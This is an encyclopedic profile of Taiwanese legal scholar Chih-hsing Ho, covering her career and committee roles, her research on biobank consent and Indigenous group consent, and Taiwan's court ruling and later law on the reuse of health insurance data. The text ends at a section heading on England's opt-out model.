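# Chih-hsing Ho: legal scholar of health data and AI at Academia Sinica

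## Training, research posts and advisory roles

Chih-hsing Ho (何之行) is a legal scholar in Taiwan who studies the law of health and genetic data and the governance of artificial intelligence. Since 2014 she has been a researcher at the Institute of European and American Studies of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy. She has served on more than twenty committees, most of which advise ministries, oversee biobanks or review research on people.

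A biobank is a collection of human biological samples linked to genetic, health and lifestyle data and kept for research. Scientists often want to use such samples and records for questions that nobody had in mind when the donor or patient gave them. Much of Ho's work concerns this secondary use, in which personal data serve a purpose other than the one for which a hospital, insurer or laboratory collected them. A common safeguard is de-identification, which means processing data so that others can no longer readily identify the person. Legal standards differ on how far this must go. Ho often compares Taiwan's rules with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018.

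Ho is an associate research fellow at one of Academia Sinica's research institutes, a rank equivalent to associate professor at a university. Her institute belongs to the academy's Division of Humanities and Social Sciences and studies Europe and America across several disciplines; the academy has a separate institute for law. The institute's recent conferences listed by Academia Sinica include meetings on feminism in the European Union and the United States, Taiwan's security, philosophy and the regulation of AI. Ho therefore works mostly among non-lawyers, which suits her training, since it was only partly in legal doctrine.

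### Education and posts

Ho took her first law degree, an LL.B., at National Taiwan University. She also studied philosophy there, according to the Irving T. Ho Foundation's *Chih-hsing Ho*, a biography from her years as an assistant professor. She then went to the United States for an LL.M. (a master's in law) at Columbia and a J.S.M. (a research master's) at Stanford. Her 2006 Stanford thesis, *Crying Out for Justice*, was about land seizures in China and the ambiguous property rights behind them.

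Ho turned to biobanks at the London School of Economics (LSE), where the law department gave her research studentships from 2006 to 2011. She also received the school's Morris Finer award for socio-legal studies, its Olive Stone scholarship, and a scholarship for study abroad from Taiwan's education ministry. Socio-legal research studies the people and institutions that make and apply law, as well as statutes and judgments. Ho earned her PhD in law with *Socio-legal perspectives on biobanking* (Ho, 2012), a thesis supervised by Alain Pottage and Tim Murphy. It combines socio-legal research with some anthropology to examine the building of a population biobank in Taiwan.

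Her first post after the doctorate was at the University of Hong Kong, where she was a research officer from 28 January 2013 to 17 April 2014, according to the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *Dr. Chih-hsing HO*. In April 2014 she joined Academia Sinica as an assistant research fellow, with recruitment awards from both the academy and the science ministry. She became an associate research fellow with tenure in February 2021. She has also been a research fellow of the Hong Kong centre since February 2019, alongside her Taipei post, and in spring 2024 she taught a master's course on the regulation of biomedical research at the University of Hong Kong.

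She also held a joint appointment at Academia Sinica's Research Center for Information Technology Innovation, as assistant research fellow from 2020 to 2021 and then as associate research fellow. This appointment ended in 2024 according to her official curriculum vitae, Academia Sinica's *Chih-hsing Ho* (2016, last revised August 2026), though the Hong Kong centre's biography lists it as current. Since November 2023 she has led the AI Governance Laboratory at her own institute, which brings together legal and technical researchers. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council and its predecessor, the science ministry, have given her an award for outstanding scholars for four separate years, most recently 2025 to 2026.

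### Sixteen funded projects

The Chinese version of her curriculum vitae, Academia Sinica's *何之行* (2016), includes a dated list of sixteen funded projects from 2015 to 2028, which the English version lacks. This list is the best single record of how her research topics changed.

Ho's earliest listed projects covered biobanks, genetics and history. She helped plan guidelines for new prenatal genetic tests (2016 to 2017), compared the rules on access to biobanks and the sharing of their data (2017 to 2018), and worked on a health ministry commission about making more use of Taiwan's biobanks (2018 to 2019). Over the same period she studied law, public health and government in British colonial Hong Kong in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as part of a larger Academia Sinica project on colonial medicine (2016 to 2018). The last historical project listed, on law in empires, followed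 (2018 to 2020).

Ho's earliest project, from 2015 to 2018, was the legal part of a programme on large-scale health information technology. Between 2017 and 2019 she was co-investigator of a study of how to share data about sensitive groups, within a larger project on privacy in the secondary use of data. In 2021 she spent five months on a project commissioned by the health ministry about people's control over their own data and the sharing of medical resources. Her two-year study of the secondary use of health data in the European Union ended in July 2025.

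Her first two projects on AI began in 2020. One examined the GDPR's "right to explanation", a disputed right of individuals to learn the reasons behind an automated decision, and what due process should mean when AI is involved. The other, on AI in medicine, ran until 2023. A project on governing generative AI followed in 2024 and 2025. Her newest grant, from August 2025 to July 2028, is for work on trustworthy "emotional AI" and the ethical rules and governance it needs.

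Ho has continued to work on genetics. In 2022 she co-convened a project on rights in genetic testing, and from 2025 to 2027 she is directing one on the governance and clinical use of genetic data. Her role in the large collaborative programmes has changed, however. Until 2023 she usually ran one component, often the legal one, of a programme that someone else directed. The generative AI project and the current genetic data project are the first on the list that she heads as overall director.

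Ho describes these subjects as connected by a "data–algorithms–action" continuum. This means following a technology from the data it uses, through its algorithms, to the decisions that people or machines then make, and asking what the law should require at each stage. She presents the continuum as a long-term aim rather than a finished theory.

### Advisory and review bodies

Her committee work also dealt first with biobanks and later with digital policy. The table lists her main roles as of August 2026. It leaves out her seats on Academia Sinica's internal committees on legal affairs, appeals and workplace bullying.

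| Body | Ho's term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Health and Welfare: biobank review panel | 2019–2023 | Ended |
| Ministry of Health and Welfare: biobank accreditation reviewers | 2019–2024 | Ended |
| Ministry of Health and Welfare: digital health steering committee | 2022–2024 | Ended |
| Ministry of Health and Welfare: biotechnology law and strategy committee | 2022–2025 | Ended |
| Ministry of Health and Welfare: technology policy advisers | From September 2023 | Current |
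| Joint Commission of Taiwan: biobank accreditation advisers | 2019–2022 | Ended |
| National Biobank Consortium: consultation and review board | 2019–2022 | Ended |
| National Biobank Consortium: review board | From June 2022 | Current |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs: digital economy advisers | From March 2025 | Current |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs: appeals and state compensation | From February 2026 | Current |
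| Ministry of Digital Affairs: human rights working group | From March 2026 | Current |
| Taiwan Biobank: ethics and governance council | From March 2019 | Current |
| Taiwan Precision Health Biobank: ethics council (vice convener) | From April 2026 | Current |
| Taipei Tzu Chi Hospital: biobank ethics committee | From July 2021 | Current |
| Academia Sinica: biomedical research ethics board | From October 2018 | Current |
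| Taiwan Centers for Disease Control: research ethics board | From January 2023 | Current |
| Tri-Service General Hospital: research ethics board | From January 2024 | Current |
| Development Center for Biotechnology: research ethics board | From January 2024 | Current |
| Taipei City Hospital: data security committee | 2021–2023 | Ended |
| Academia Sinica: generative AI risk committee | From January 2025 | Current |
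| Academia Sinica: open data policy committee | 2025–2026 | Ended |

Ho's biobank roles were at two levels, which are easy to confuse because of their English names. Her English curriculum vitae lists the health ministry's panel as the "Biobank Ethics and Governance Council", almost the same name as that of the council inside Taiwan Biobank, the national population biobank run at Academia Sinica. The ministry's panel, whose Chinese title means "biobank review panel", belonged to the regulator. Her accreditation roles were also part of the external oversight of biobanks. She was one of the ministry's reviewers, and she advised the Joint Commission of Taiwan, which inspects health and research bodies, on the design of the accreditation system.

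An ethics committee, by contrast, is part of the biobank itself, and reviews and supervises how the biobank is run. The law sets the rules for its membership, which are listed in a Ministry of Health and Welfare form that biobanks complete, *人體生物資料庫倫理委員會 委員名單*. A committee has nine to fifteen members. At least half must be lawyers, social workers, information security managers or other impartial members of the public, and at least two thirds must come from outside the institution. As a lawyer, Ho counts towards the non-medical half. She can also count towards the outside two thirds at the Tzu Chi hospital, but not at Taiwan Biobank, because Academia Sinica employs her.

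The Hong Kong centre also mentions her appointment to a Health Insurance Data Access Committee, but gives no dates. Academia Sinica's list does not include it. If the title is accurate, this role is the closest to her writing on the reuse of health insurance records.

Ho's three roles at the Ministry of Digital Affairs carry quite different powers. The digital economy council only gives policy advice. The ministry set it up with the minister as chair and three deputy ministers as vice-chairs, and Ho is one of its 45 advisers. The ministry planned two council meetings a year from 2025, so her influence on any policy through the council is small.

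The appeals committee decides administrative appeals, which people who object to an official decision can bring before they go to court. It also handles claims for compensation from the state. In a routine case from before Ho's time, recorded in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部訴願決定書*, the committee refused to hear a complaint from September 2022 because the complainant had not supplied the decision under appeal, even after the ministry allowed twenty days to correct the omission.

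The Ministry of Digital Affairs' human rights working group collects human rights issues, coordinates and supervises the ministry's work on them, and acts as the contact point for the cabinet's human rights task force, according to its terms of reference (*數位發展部人權工作小組設置要點*). It normally meets every six months. Members receive no salary, though outside experts may claim attendance fees and travel costs. The 2026 membership roster (*數位發展部人權工作小組第 2 屆委員名冊*) lists Ho as one of five outside experts alongside eight officials, with a term that runs to 9 March 2028.

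### What the minutes reveal

Ho's committee seats do not show that she influenced decisions, and opinions in the available minutes can rarely be traced to her. For example, the human rights group's meeting of 1 July 2026 covered questions related to ones she has written about. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *數位發展部人權工作小組第 4 次會議紀錄* (2026), participants asked the ministry to explain more clearly what legal effect follows when an organisation de-identifies data under the national standard. They also wanted standard licence terms to settle copyright disputes over government data that developers use to train AI models. But the ministry published the remarks without speakers' names and recorded attendance only on a separate sign-in sheet, so the minutes do not show whether Ho made either proposal or attended the meeting.

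The disease control agency's research ethics board keeps slightly fuller minutes. It decides whether studies on people may go ahead and monitors them until they end. Ho's first meeting was in January 2023, where she sat as one of three outside members without a biomedical background. According to the Taiwan CDC's *疾病管制署人體研究倫理審查會 112年第 1 次會議 會議紀錄* (2023), the board discussed a study of bird flu antibodies whose staff had enrolled people from the wrong districts and of the wrong birth years, and had lost samples. It told the team to review its procedures and reduce the errors. It also approved the final report of an HIV prevention study by nine votes to none, after the chair asked the three outside members for their views. Nine members were present, including Ho, so this is a rare case where her vote is known.

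A year later the board debated whether the agency needed a separate unit to protect research participants. One speaker explained that Academia Sinica has an advisory council, supervised by a vice president, that ranks above its ethics boards. The speaker was probably Ho, who joined by video and was the only member from Academia Sinica at the meeting, but the Taiwan CDC's minutes, *疾病管制署人體研究倫理審查會113年第1次會議 會議紀錄* (2024), do not attribute opinions by name. The remark described existing practice and does not show which arrangement the speaker preferred.

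Even less is public about Academia Sinica's generative AI risk committee, which Ho joined in January 2025. Some fifteen months earlier, as Ting and Chung (2023) reported in *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, Academia Sinica researchers had withdrawn a trial chatbot that answered a question about National Day with China's date, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. In December 2025 the academy advised its researchers on the responsible use of generative AI in Academia Sinica's *本院使用生成式AI之參考指引* (2025). The announcement credits the academy as a whole, so it is not evidence that the committee or Ho drafted the text.

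### Collaborators

Ho's closest documented collaborators on genetic testing come from science and medicine. She ran the 2022 project on the subject and edited the resulting book with Y. Henry Sun (孫以瀚) of Academia Sinica's Institute of Molecular Biology and Tsai Fu-chang (蔡甫昌), a professor of medical education and bioethics at National Taiwan University. Sun has also lectured on AI (Sun 2024, *Generative AI and Research*). The Taiwan CDC's *疾病管制署人體研究倫理審查會 112-113 年委員名單*, its ethics board's roster for 2023 and 2024, lists both Tsai and Ho. Ho's co-authors for the health ministry's commission on the use of biobanks were Huang Chung-yi (黃仲毅) and Liu Yun-ju (劉韻如).

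Her AI laboratory has brought in legal scholars from abroad. Calvin Ho of Monash University in Australia gave the keynote on language models and digital health at a workshop she opened in June 2025 (Academia Sinica, *生成式 AI 治理工作坊*, 2025). That October she moderated a talk by Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, who works on bioscience innovation law at the University of Copenhagen. He spoke about the balance between innovation, ethics and law in medical AI (Academia Sinica, *AI in Smart Healthcare*, 2025).

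## Biobanks, genetic research and group consent

In her doctoral thesis on Taiwan's population biobank, Ho argued that the consent rules did more to make the project acceptable than to give participants control over it. She also argued that individual consent could not protect Indigenous peoples, because genetic findings about a people affect members who never took part. She took up this second argument in her 2017 article on group consent, which means a community's agreement in addition to each participant's.

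Ho combined legal analysis with fieldwork. In 2009 and 2010 she interviewed the biobank's scientists, a government official, human rights lawyers, members of the project's ethics council and Indigenous people, and obtained some of the biobank's unpublished papers. Her evidence is limited in two ways. Her chapter on consent quotes only seven Indigenous people, and many of those she interviewed said they could not speak for their peoples. She also had limited access to drafts of Taiwan's biobank law, so she explains its passage through the politics around it rather than changes in the text.

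### Taiwan Biobank and the 2010 Act

The government launched its plan for Taiwan Biobank in 2005. It wanted samples and health information from 200,000 healthy volunteers aged 30 to 70, whom researchers would follow for years to learn how genes and environment together cause common diseases. According to *Biobank Governance* (Harmon, Yen and Tang 2018), scientists and officials planned the project almost entirely among themselves. They modelled it on UK Biobank but organised the first pilot around ethnic groups, without openly discussing how to define them. In 2006 the Taiwan Association for Human Rights asked Academia Sinica to publish the project's procedures, and the academy refused.

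Ho describes how this left no one clearly responsible for oversight. Academia Sinica's research ethics board approved the first 1,000 samples in 2008, before the project had an ethics council of its own. In May 2009 the new council voted 11 to 7 to let collection continue, although its members had agreed to decide by consensus. Some members complained that 30% to 50% of participants had mistaken the project for a health check. Parliament had already frozen half the budget until a law was in place, and in July 2009 the health department halted collection at every biobank in the country. Researchers then wanted a law so they could resume work, while human rights groups wanted one to restrain researchers. Parliament passed the Human Biobank Management Act on 7 January 2010, about a week after the bill left committee.

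The Act applies to all biobanks in Taiwan and covers samples and the data linked to them. An operator needs a government permit, an ethics committee and each participant's written consent. Article 7 lists seventeen matters that the operator must explain to participants before they consent, including the purposes of collection, possible effects on relatives or an ethnic group, and expected commercial uses.

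Lawyers disagree about what kind of consent this list requires. Ho reads it as specific consent, meaning agreement to known uses. This works poorly for a long-running biobank because nobody can describe its future studies when participants donate. The pilot had asked for broad consent, under which participants agree to later medical research if an ethics committee approves it. Harmon and colleagues read the Act as allowing such general consent. The wording allows both readings because it requires operators to explain the range and duration of use but, as Ho points out, does not settle whether each new study needs fresh consent.

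Ho was also right that the quarrel over supervision had ended only temporarily. In September 2016 Academia Sinica's board suspended the biobank's activities because the biobank had expanded its plans to include 100,000 hospital patients without the board's prior approval. The board appears to have accepted the change in March 2017, but Harmon and colleagues still considered the conflict over authority unresolved in 2018.

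### From steward to investor

Ho explains this history through "biovalue", roughly the scientific and commercial worth that tissue and genetic data gain when research can use them. She draws on the anthropologist Kaushik Sunder Rajan's work on how biotechnology and capitalism develop together, and on the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of how modern states came to manage the births, diseases and deaths of their populations. A welfare state acts as a steward when it pools the risks of illness and looks after public health. A population biobank serves that purpose too, but also gives the state an asset for competing in the world biotechnology market. In Ho's view, this turns the state from a steward into an investor and its population into a resource.

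Ho's best evidence is the difference between the biobank's plans and its appeal to volunteers. In their proposal, the planners anticipated industrial uses and expected the biobank to eventually support itself from its earnings. Volunteers received a booklet whose cover showed people hand in hand on the island of Taiwan, with a call to build a healthy new age together. However, the consent form stated that participants gave up any claim to commercial benefits, and the project ran entirely on government money when Ho wrote. The thesis shows that the planners hoped for commercial returns, but not that the state was already behaving as an investor.

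A simpler reason for biobanks to look for income is that they are expensive to run. *Has the biobank bubble burst?* (Chalmers, Nicol and colleagues, 2016), which has fifteen authors including Ho, reviewed biobanks in seven countries. It describes three waves of difficulty, the first over ethics and governance, the second over common standards for sharing data, and the third over money. Singapore closed its national tissue bank in 2011 because too few researchers used it, and Australia cut its national biobank budget in 2013. The authors hoped that new technology and better engagement with communities would lower costs in a fourth wave. The review does not list who wrote which part, so its conclusions are not evidence of Ho's own position.

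Ho supports her criticism of consent with firmer detail. The procedure took about 23 minutes per volunteer and involved a 13-page booklet. Before the procedure, 45.7% of participants had attended a recruiting event, usually a half-hour talk by the biobank's nurses. Few participants asked significant questions when they came to sign. Ho concludes that consent served to legitimise the project. Her figures show that many volunteers learned about the biobank mainly from the people recruiting them, but they do not measure how much the volunteers understood. One Indigenous woman in her focus group said she did not much mind whether consent was complete, as long as the research would help others.

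Ho then considers whether ownership would protect participants better. Her main example is the American case of John Moore, whose doctor developed a patented cell line from his spleen without telling him. In 1990 the California Supreme Court refused to treat the cells as Moore's property, partly because researchers would otherwise have to investigate the origin of every sample. The court thought a doctor's duty to inform patients protected them enough. Ho favours the dissenting view that consent gives a patient only the power to refuse, with no share in the proceeds and no claim against companies that later use the tissue.

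Following the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, Ho treats tissue donation as a gift that obliges the receiver to give something back, and she does not propose a market in tissue. Taiwan's 2010 rules on commercial profits partly meet this obligation. Biobanks and commercial users agree by contract on a percentage of the profit, or on a set fee if they cannot estimate it. The money goes to a particular population if its contribution is identifiable, and otherwise to the population as a whole. Ho objects that the rules share profit without sharing power, but she says little about how 200,000 participants would exercise control. She also concedes that ownership, like consent, is mainly an individual right, whereas people share their genes with relatives and wider groups.

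### Why individual consent falls short

Findings about a population describe everyone in it, including people who refused to take part, and they still stand if a participant later withdraws. Ho identifies two harms this can cause Taiwan's Indigenous peoples, who make up about 2% of the population. The first is stigma. Since the 1990s, geneticists have published papers on alcoholism among Indigenous people, which critics say strengthened an old stereotype and drew attention away from the social causes of alcoholism. The second is legal. Indigenous status in Taiwan depends on government recognition, so opponents could use a study of ancestry to argue against a people's claim to that status.

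Ho therefore wants group consent in addition to individual consent whenever a biobank plans to recruit Indigenous people. Some of her interviewees went further and said that the group's decision should override the individual's.

Taiwan already had such a rule when she began her fieldwork. Article 21 of the Indigenous Peoples Basic Law of 2005 required anyone doing academic research in Indigenous regions to consult the people concerned and obtain their consent. It did not specify who should give consent or how.

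The dispute over saliva from 29 Kavalan (also spelled Kebalan) people exposed this gap. In January 2007 a research team from Mackay Memorial Hospital collected the samples in Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast, for a government-funded study of the origins and migrations of Austronesian peoples. According to Harmon and colleagues, the team had first planned to take blood but switched to saliva after an elder objected that blood was sacred. The Kavalan Development Association, a non-governmental group that promotes Kavalan rights, complained that the team had not obtained the community assembly's agreement. Ho explains that the association also feared for the people's recently won legal status, because earlier publications had suggested that the plains peoples, from whom most Kavalan descend, were not genetically distinctive.

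The funding council sided with the association. On 1 April 2007, hospital representatives publicly destroyed the samples in front of Kavalan witnesses. Tsai (2023) reports in *Resisting Biocolonialism* that the lead researcher also had to seal the data permanently and sign an undertaking never to publish from them.

Tsai, a sociologist at Academia Sinica, adds that the researchers had obtained consent from the chief and elders as well as from the 29 participants. Ho's discussion of the case leaves this out. The researchers had therefore consulted the group in some form, and the dispute was about which body could speak for it. The case is good evidence that individual consent did not settle the matter, but weaker evidence that a duty to ask the group would have prevented the dispute.

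### How the rule works now

The Human Subjects Research Act, passed in 2011, made the duty clearer. Its Article 15 applies according to a study's purpose rather than its location. Researchers who set out to study Indigenous peoples must consult them and obtain their consent. A study of Taiwan's whole population may include Indigenous volunteers without this consultation and consent, provided it draws no conclusions about Indigenous peoples. The Council of Indigenous Peoples, the government body responsible, gave this interpretation in 2022 when Tsai asked about research using Taiwan Biobank.

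Regulations issued on 31 December 2015 set out the procedure, and an office under contract to the council has run it since 2016. The scope of the study determines who decides.

| Scope of the study | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples in general | A central meeting of sixteen representatives of the peoples, with outside experts, chaired by the council's head or an Indigenous deputy |
| The Indigenous people of one township, such as the Tao on Orchid Island | A township meeting with local representatives, such as the township head and the director of the health clinic |
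| One community, such as Ita Thao at Sun Moon Lake | The community's own assembly |

Researchers need the group's consent again before they publish. At the start of a study, nobody knows what it will find or how the researchers will present it, and stigma spreads mainly through publication. Several of Ho's interviewees had asked for this second decision. One said she would not have signed if she had known the findings would harm her people. The drawback is that a group can block accurate results after the work is finished.

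### Consent as a process

Two years after the regulations, Ho examined the new measures in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Biobanking and Biomedical Research* (2017). She argued that consent should be a process that ensures people understand the research, have some power over it and can trust those who run it, rather than a mere transaction in which they chiefly receive a prescribed list of information and sign.

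In an interview for Ho's thesis, an Indigenous doctor told her that health workers could explain prevention through taboo, the traditional rules about what to avoid, rather than through medical terms. He also warned that when someone is translating from another language into Mandarin, a sentence that sounds like agreement may express reluctance. Ho suggested that local people help recruit participants and seek their consent.

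Consent forms can support such a process. *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms in East Asia* (Yoshizawa, Sasongko and colleagues, 2017) compared four forms for genetic research from Japan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Ho was one of the four authors and probably analysed the two Taiwanese forms. The paper found that, besides recording agreement, forms could offer later contact, involve families or communities, and warn of social risks such as genetic discrimination. It also described a Malaysian study whose researchers consulted community elders before visiting Indigenous villages. Yoshizawa and colleagues acknowledged that four forms could not represent the region. They also analysed only the forms' wording, and Ho's own account of the 23-minute procedure shows how little a full booklet may achieve in practice.

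### Who speaks for the group

Ho acknowledged in her thesis that group consent needs a legitimate representative and that her interviewees could not name one for all Indigenous peoples. Taiwan Biobank's advisers on ethics and law had suggested leaving the decision to village meetings of elders or local officials. Ho replied that the biobank would analyse Indigenous people as a single category, so a village could not consent on behalf of everyone affected. In her view, Indigenous peoples should choose their own representatives, but she did not offer a procedure for researchers to follow until they do.

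The 2015 regulations filled the gap with a central meeting under a government council. One of Ho's interviewees had rejected the council in 2010 as a branch of the state, and Tsai heard the same complaint from Indigenous doctors in 2019 and 2020. Members of one people may also disagree with each other. When activists attacked a researcher who had sought patents based on samples from about 1,500 Atayal people, the Atayal director of a local clinic defended him, saying many patients hoped to benefit from his work on gout. The researcher withdrew the applications.

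Group consent can also override people who want to take part. In April 2011 Taiwan Biobank destroyed the Indigenous samples it had collected, because no community assembly had approved them. It later accepted individual Indigenous volunteers but stored their samples separately and withheld them from research until the group agreed. A biobank scientist told Tsai that some of these volunteers were angry that they could not decide for themselves.

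Between 2016 and 2022, the consultation system approved 100 studies and rejected 12, by Tsai's count. Three of the rejected studies were about Indigenous genetics, but none of the approved ones were. One of the three, which the central meeting declined to consider, concerned ancient DNA from a people without official recognition. The others were a general study of Indigenous genomes and a comparison of Y chromosomes in Atayal and Truku men. Three cases are too few to prove that the system blocks genetic research, but Tsai also found that many scientists had stopped applying because they feared accusations.

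Tsai's findings support Ho's warning about transactional consent. The law lets groups decide at the start and again before publication, but does little to involve them in between. By contrast, a New Zealand project employed two Māori elders to accompany samples into the laboratory and check how researchers handled and destroyed them.

### Genetic data in the clinic

Ho's current genetics project and the book on genetic testing she co-edited in 2023 deal with the clinical use of genetic data. One example is the polygenic risk score, an estimate of a person's inherited risk of a disease. Researchers count how many copies of each of many gene variants the person carries (none, one or two), multiply each count by a weight that reflects the variant's link to the disease, and add up the results. They usually estimate the weights from large collections such as biobanks, and the scores tend to be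 less accurate for populations those collections hardly include.

A people that refuses genetic research may therefore avoid stigma but receive less accurate predictions. A doctor from Taiwan's Indigenous medical association told Tsai that he had begun to reconsider the refusal after a meeting in Hawaii in 2018. He had expected Indigenous doctors from New Zealand and Australia to reject genetic research too, but they welcomed it because they believed it could one day help their peoples.

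## Reuse of health records and the right to opt out

Ho's second line of research examines what the law should offer patients in Taiwan in place of consent when their insurance records go to researchers. Unlike biobank volunteers, who sign a consent form before giving a sample, these patients sign nothing, and they can hardly avoid creating the records because National Health Insurance (NHI) is compulsory. Ho seeks to balance privacy with the public value of research through a dedicated statute, a right to opt out and closer checks on access.

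### How insurance records reach researchers

Taiwan introduced its national health insurance in 1995, and it covers about 99% of the population, according to Chen Yi-yu and Tsai Fu-chang (2024) of National Taiwan University Hospital's ethics centre. To get paid, hospitals and clinics must send the insurance agency their patients' medical and medication records, prescriptions and treatment notes. The agency also holds test results and medical images.

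From 2000 until June 2016, the National Health Research Institutes supplied researchers with a database built from these records. Researchers can now apply to the insurance agency's service centre or to the health ministry's data centre, which also holds birth, death and disability records. Both centres replace direct identifiers with codes and ask applicants for an ethics committee's approval.

In 2012 campaigners wrote to the agency refusing to let it release their records for any purpose other than running the insurance. The agency rejected the request, and the administrative courts upheld the rejection. Seven petitioners went to the Constitutional Court in December 2017. They did not dispute that the agency could use the records to run the insurance.

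### Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13

On 12 August 2022, the Constitutional Court (憲法法庭) held in *111年憲判字第13號* (2022), or Judgment 111-Hsien-Pan-13, that the right to information privacy normally lets people consent before others use their data and control that use afterwards, including by stopping it. Ho had already argued in *Configuration of the Notion of Privacy as a Fundamental Right in Taiwan* (2019) that privacy had changed from a right to be let alone into control over one's own information. She used the Court's earlier rulings to show how privacy became a fundamental right in Taiwan.

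The fifteen justices voted separately on each point.

| Question | Ruling | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Is the research clause of the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) clear enough? | Yes, constitutional | 14–1 |
| Is the clause proportionate? | Yes, constitutional | 10–5 |
| Does the law provide independent oversight of data protection? | No, and possibly unconstitutional | 9–6 |
| Does a statute properly govern the supply of NHI records to others? | No, unconstitutional | 15–0 |
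| Can people stop the secondary use of their NHI records? | No, unconstitutional | 12–3 |

The PDPA generally forbids the use of medical, genetic and health-check data. Its research clause exempts government agencies and academic institutions that need the data for medical or public health research or statistics, provided the data do not identify a specific person. The Court applied a stricter test than it had used for fingerprints in 2005, because health records can reveal much about a person's life, including work injuries and domestic violence. It still upheld the clause. The majority accepted coded data as the least intrusive workable option because researchers need to compare many details about the same patient, which fully anonymous data would not allow.

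On oversight the Court only issued a warning. It left the legislature free to create one general regulator or several specialised ones.

The lack of a statutory basis was more serious. The National Health Insurance Act left the storage and use of the records to the PDPA, a general framework law, and the ministry and the agency had filled the gap with their own administrative rules. The Court held that a statute must specify who may store and supply the records, for which purposes, on what conditions and under whose supervision.

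The PDPA let people stop the use of their data if its accuracy was in dispute, the original purpose had ended or someone had broken the law. These grounds did not help a patient who objected to lawful research. The Court gave the authorities three years to legislate on oversight, the statutory basis and the opt-out. If no opt-out law existed by then, people could demand that secondary use of their records stop. Ho pointed out in a March 2025 lecture to a hospital ethics course that the Court did not halt the supply of data in the meantime.

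### Balance and its critics

Ho described the balance between secondary use and privacy as the core of the judgment in *The Integration, Application and Data Governance of Biomedical and Healthcare Data in NHS England* (*Taiwan Law Review*, 2022). The five justices who dissented on proportionality thought the majority had barely weighed secondary use against privacy.

Justice Hwang Jau-yuan (黃昭元) wrote for all five in *111年憲判字第13號判決部分不同意見書* (2022). He accepted that researchers should be able to use insurance records, but objected that the majority had treated all medical and public health research as an especially important public interest, though it ranges from epidemic control to student theses and studies commissioned by companies. The authorities had cited 7,177 papers produced from the database between 2006 and 2021, but the number of papers does not measure how important each use was.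 Hwang also objected that the agency offered only two sizes of dataset, a sample of two million people or the whole population, regardless of what a study needed.

Hwang conceded that the petitioners had not shown widespread harm from the research, but he thought people still needed a protection that did not depend on the goodwill of officials and researchers. Since they had lost the chance to consent beforehand, the law should, in his view, at least give them a right to opt out afterwards.

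The authorities replied that an opt-out would be expensive and would bias research samples. Hwang noted that biobanks in Taiwan already had to let participants withdraw, and that researchers already worked with a sample of the population. His second answer is weaker than his first, because a properly drawn sample leaves people out by chance, whereas people who opt out may differ in health or circumstances from those who stay. Even a few opt-outs could matter in a study of a rare or stigmatised disease. Three justices, led by Tsai Tzung-jen (蔡宗珍), voted against the opt-out ruling.

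Three of the five, including Justices Hsu Tzong-li (許宗力) and Hsieh Ming-yang (謝銘洋), also wrote separately. Hsu argued in his partial dissent (2022) that coding the data could not count as the least intrusive method without an independent outside body to monitor their use. Patients cannot see what happens to their records, so they cannot supervise the state themselves. Hsieh wrote in another partial dissent (2022) that the public interest has real meaning only if the state fully respects information privacy.

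Chen-Hung Chang (張陳弘), a law professor at Fu Jen Catholic University, makes a different criticism in *111年憲判字第13號判決評析* (2024). The agency had relied on the PDPA's research clause to supply its database to others, but the Court examined the clause as a general rule, separately from the insurance law and the agency's use of it. Chang concludes that the judgment gives almost no guidance on how to design a lawful system. This criticism is fair on de-identification and on which kinds of research deserve access, but less so on the opt-out, where the Court listed what the legislature had to decide. Ho also put question marks beside the judgment's scope in her lecture slides, so she evidently did not think it had settled everything.

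### Taiwan's new insurance data law

The three-year deadline expired on 12 August 2025. Two months earlier, a legislative committee was still reviewing the government's bill, as the health ministry's report of June 2025 shows. The legislature passed the National Health Insurance Data Management Act on 2 December 2025. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the broadcaster ETTV America's *健保新法上路！違規最高罰1千萬 一情況恐關10年* (2026). In the almost one year between the deadline and the Act taking effect, people who wanted to opt out had to rely on the judgment itself.

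Government bodies and Taiwanese hospitals, universities and research institutions can apply for the data. Companies cannot apply on their own account, and nobody may use the data for commercial profit. A review panel, with at least half its members from outside government, helps decide on research applications. Approved researchers must work where and how the authorities specify, and their results must not identify anyone. If a project produces industrial benefits within fifteen years of the application, the applicant must pay a share into the insurance fund. Unauthorised use carries a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million; Taiwan News put the maximum at about US$318,000.

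People can withdraw all or part of their records from secondary use. The insurance agency accepts requests at its branch offices or through its app, and withdrawal does not affect insurance benefits, according to the agency's *全民健康保險資料管理條例 QA* (2025). The agency has thirty days to mark the records, and withdrawal does not apply to earlier uses.

The Act also barred new research applications for its first thirty days so that people could opt out first. It treats anyone who did not opt out then as having consented, though they can still opt out later. The Court had allowed research without prior consent and asked for a right to stop it. Describing people who did not opt out as having consented is odd, since they may not have heard of the choice.

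The opt-out has two exceptions. The authorities may still supply a person's records when the law requires it, for example to a court or to another government body carrying out its legal duties. They may also supply records to government bodies to avert an urgent danger to life, health or property, but then the purpose and period of use must be public. The first exception could become broad, because other laws determine each body's duties.

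Independent oversight of personal data is still being set up. Amendments to the PDPA in 2023 named a Personal Data Protection Commission as the future regulator, and its preparatory office opened that December. Further amendments, promulgated on 11 November 2025, would give the commission power over government agencies as well as private organisations and tighten the rules on reporting data breaches. But Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) reported in March that these amendments had no effective date and that the commission did not yet formally exist. It was still a preparatory office in September, when it submitted written comments to a legislative hearing, according to *立委王正旭攜手醫師公會全聯會* (2026).

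The insurance data law creates an advisory council, and at least three quarters of its members must be experts, representatives of rights and patient groups, or impartial members of the public. But the health ministry both manages the data and appoints the council, so the council is a weaker check than the outside body Hsu wanted.

The law also covers only insurance data. Wang Cheng-hsu (王正旭), the legislator who held the September hearing, said the rules for researchers' use of cancer registries, screening results, death statistics and hospital records still needed clarification. The records of dead patients are another difficulty, which Ho discussed in a March 2021 newspaper column. A draft law discussed at the hearing would exclude people who had objected while alive and let relatives object for those who had left no instructions.

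### The English model and its opt-out

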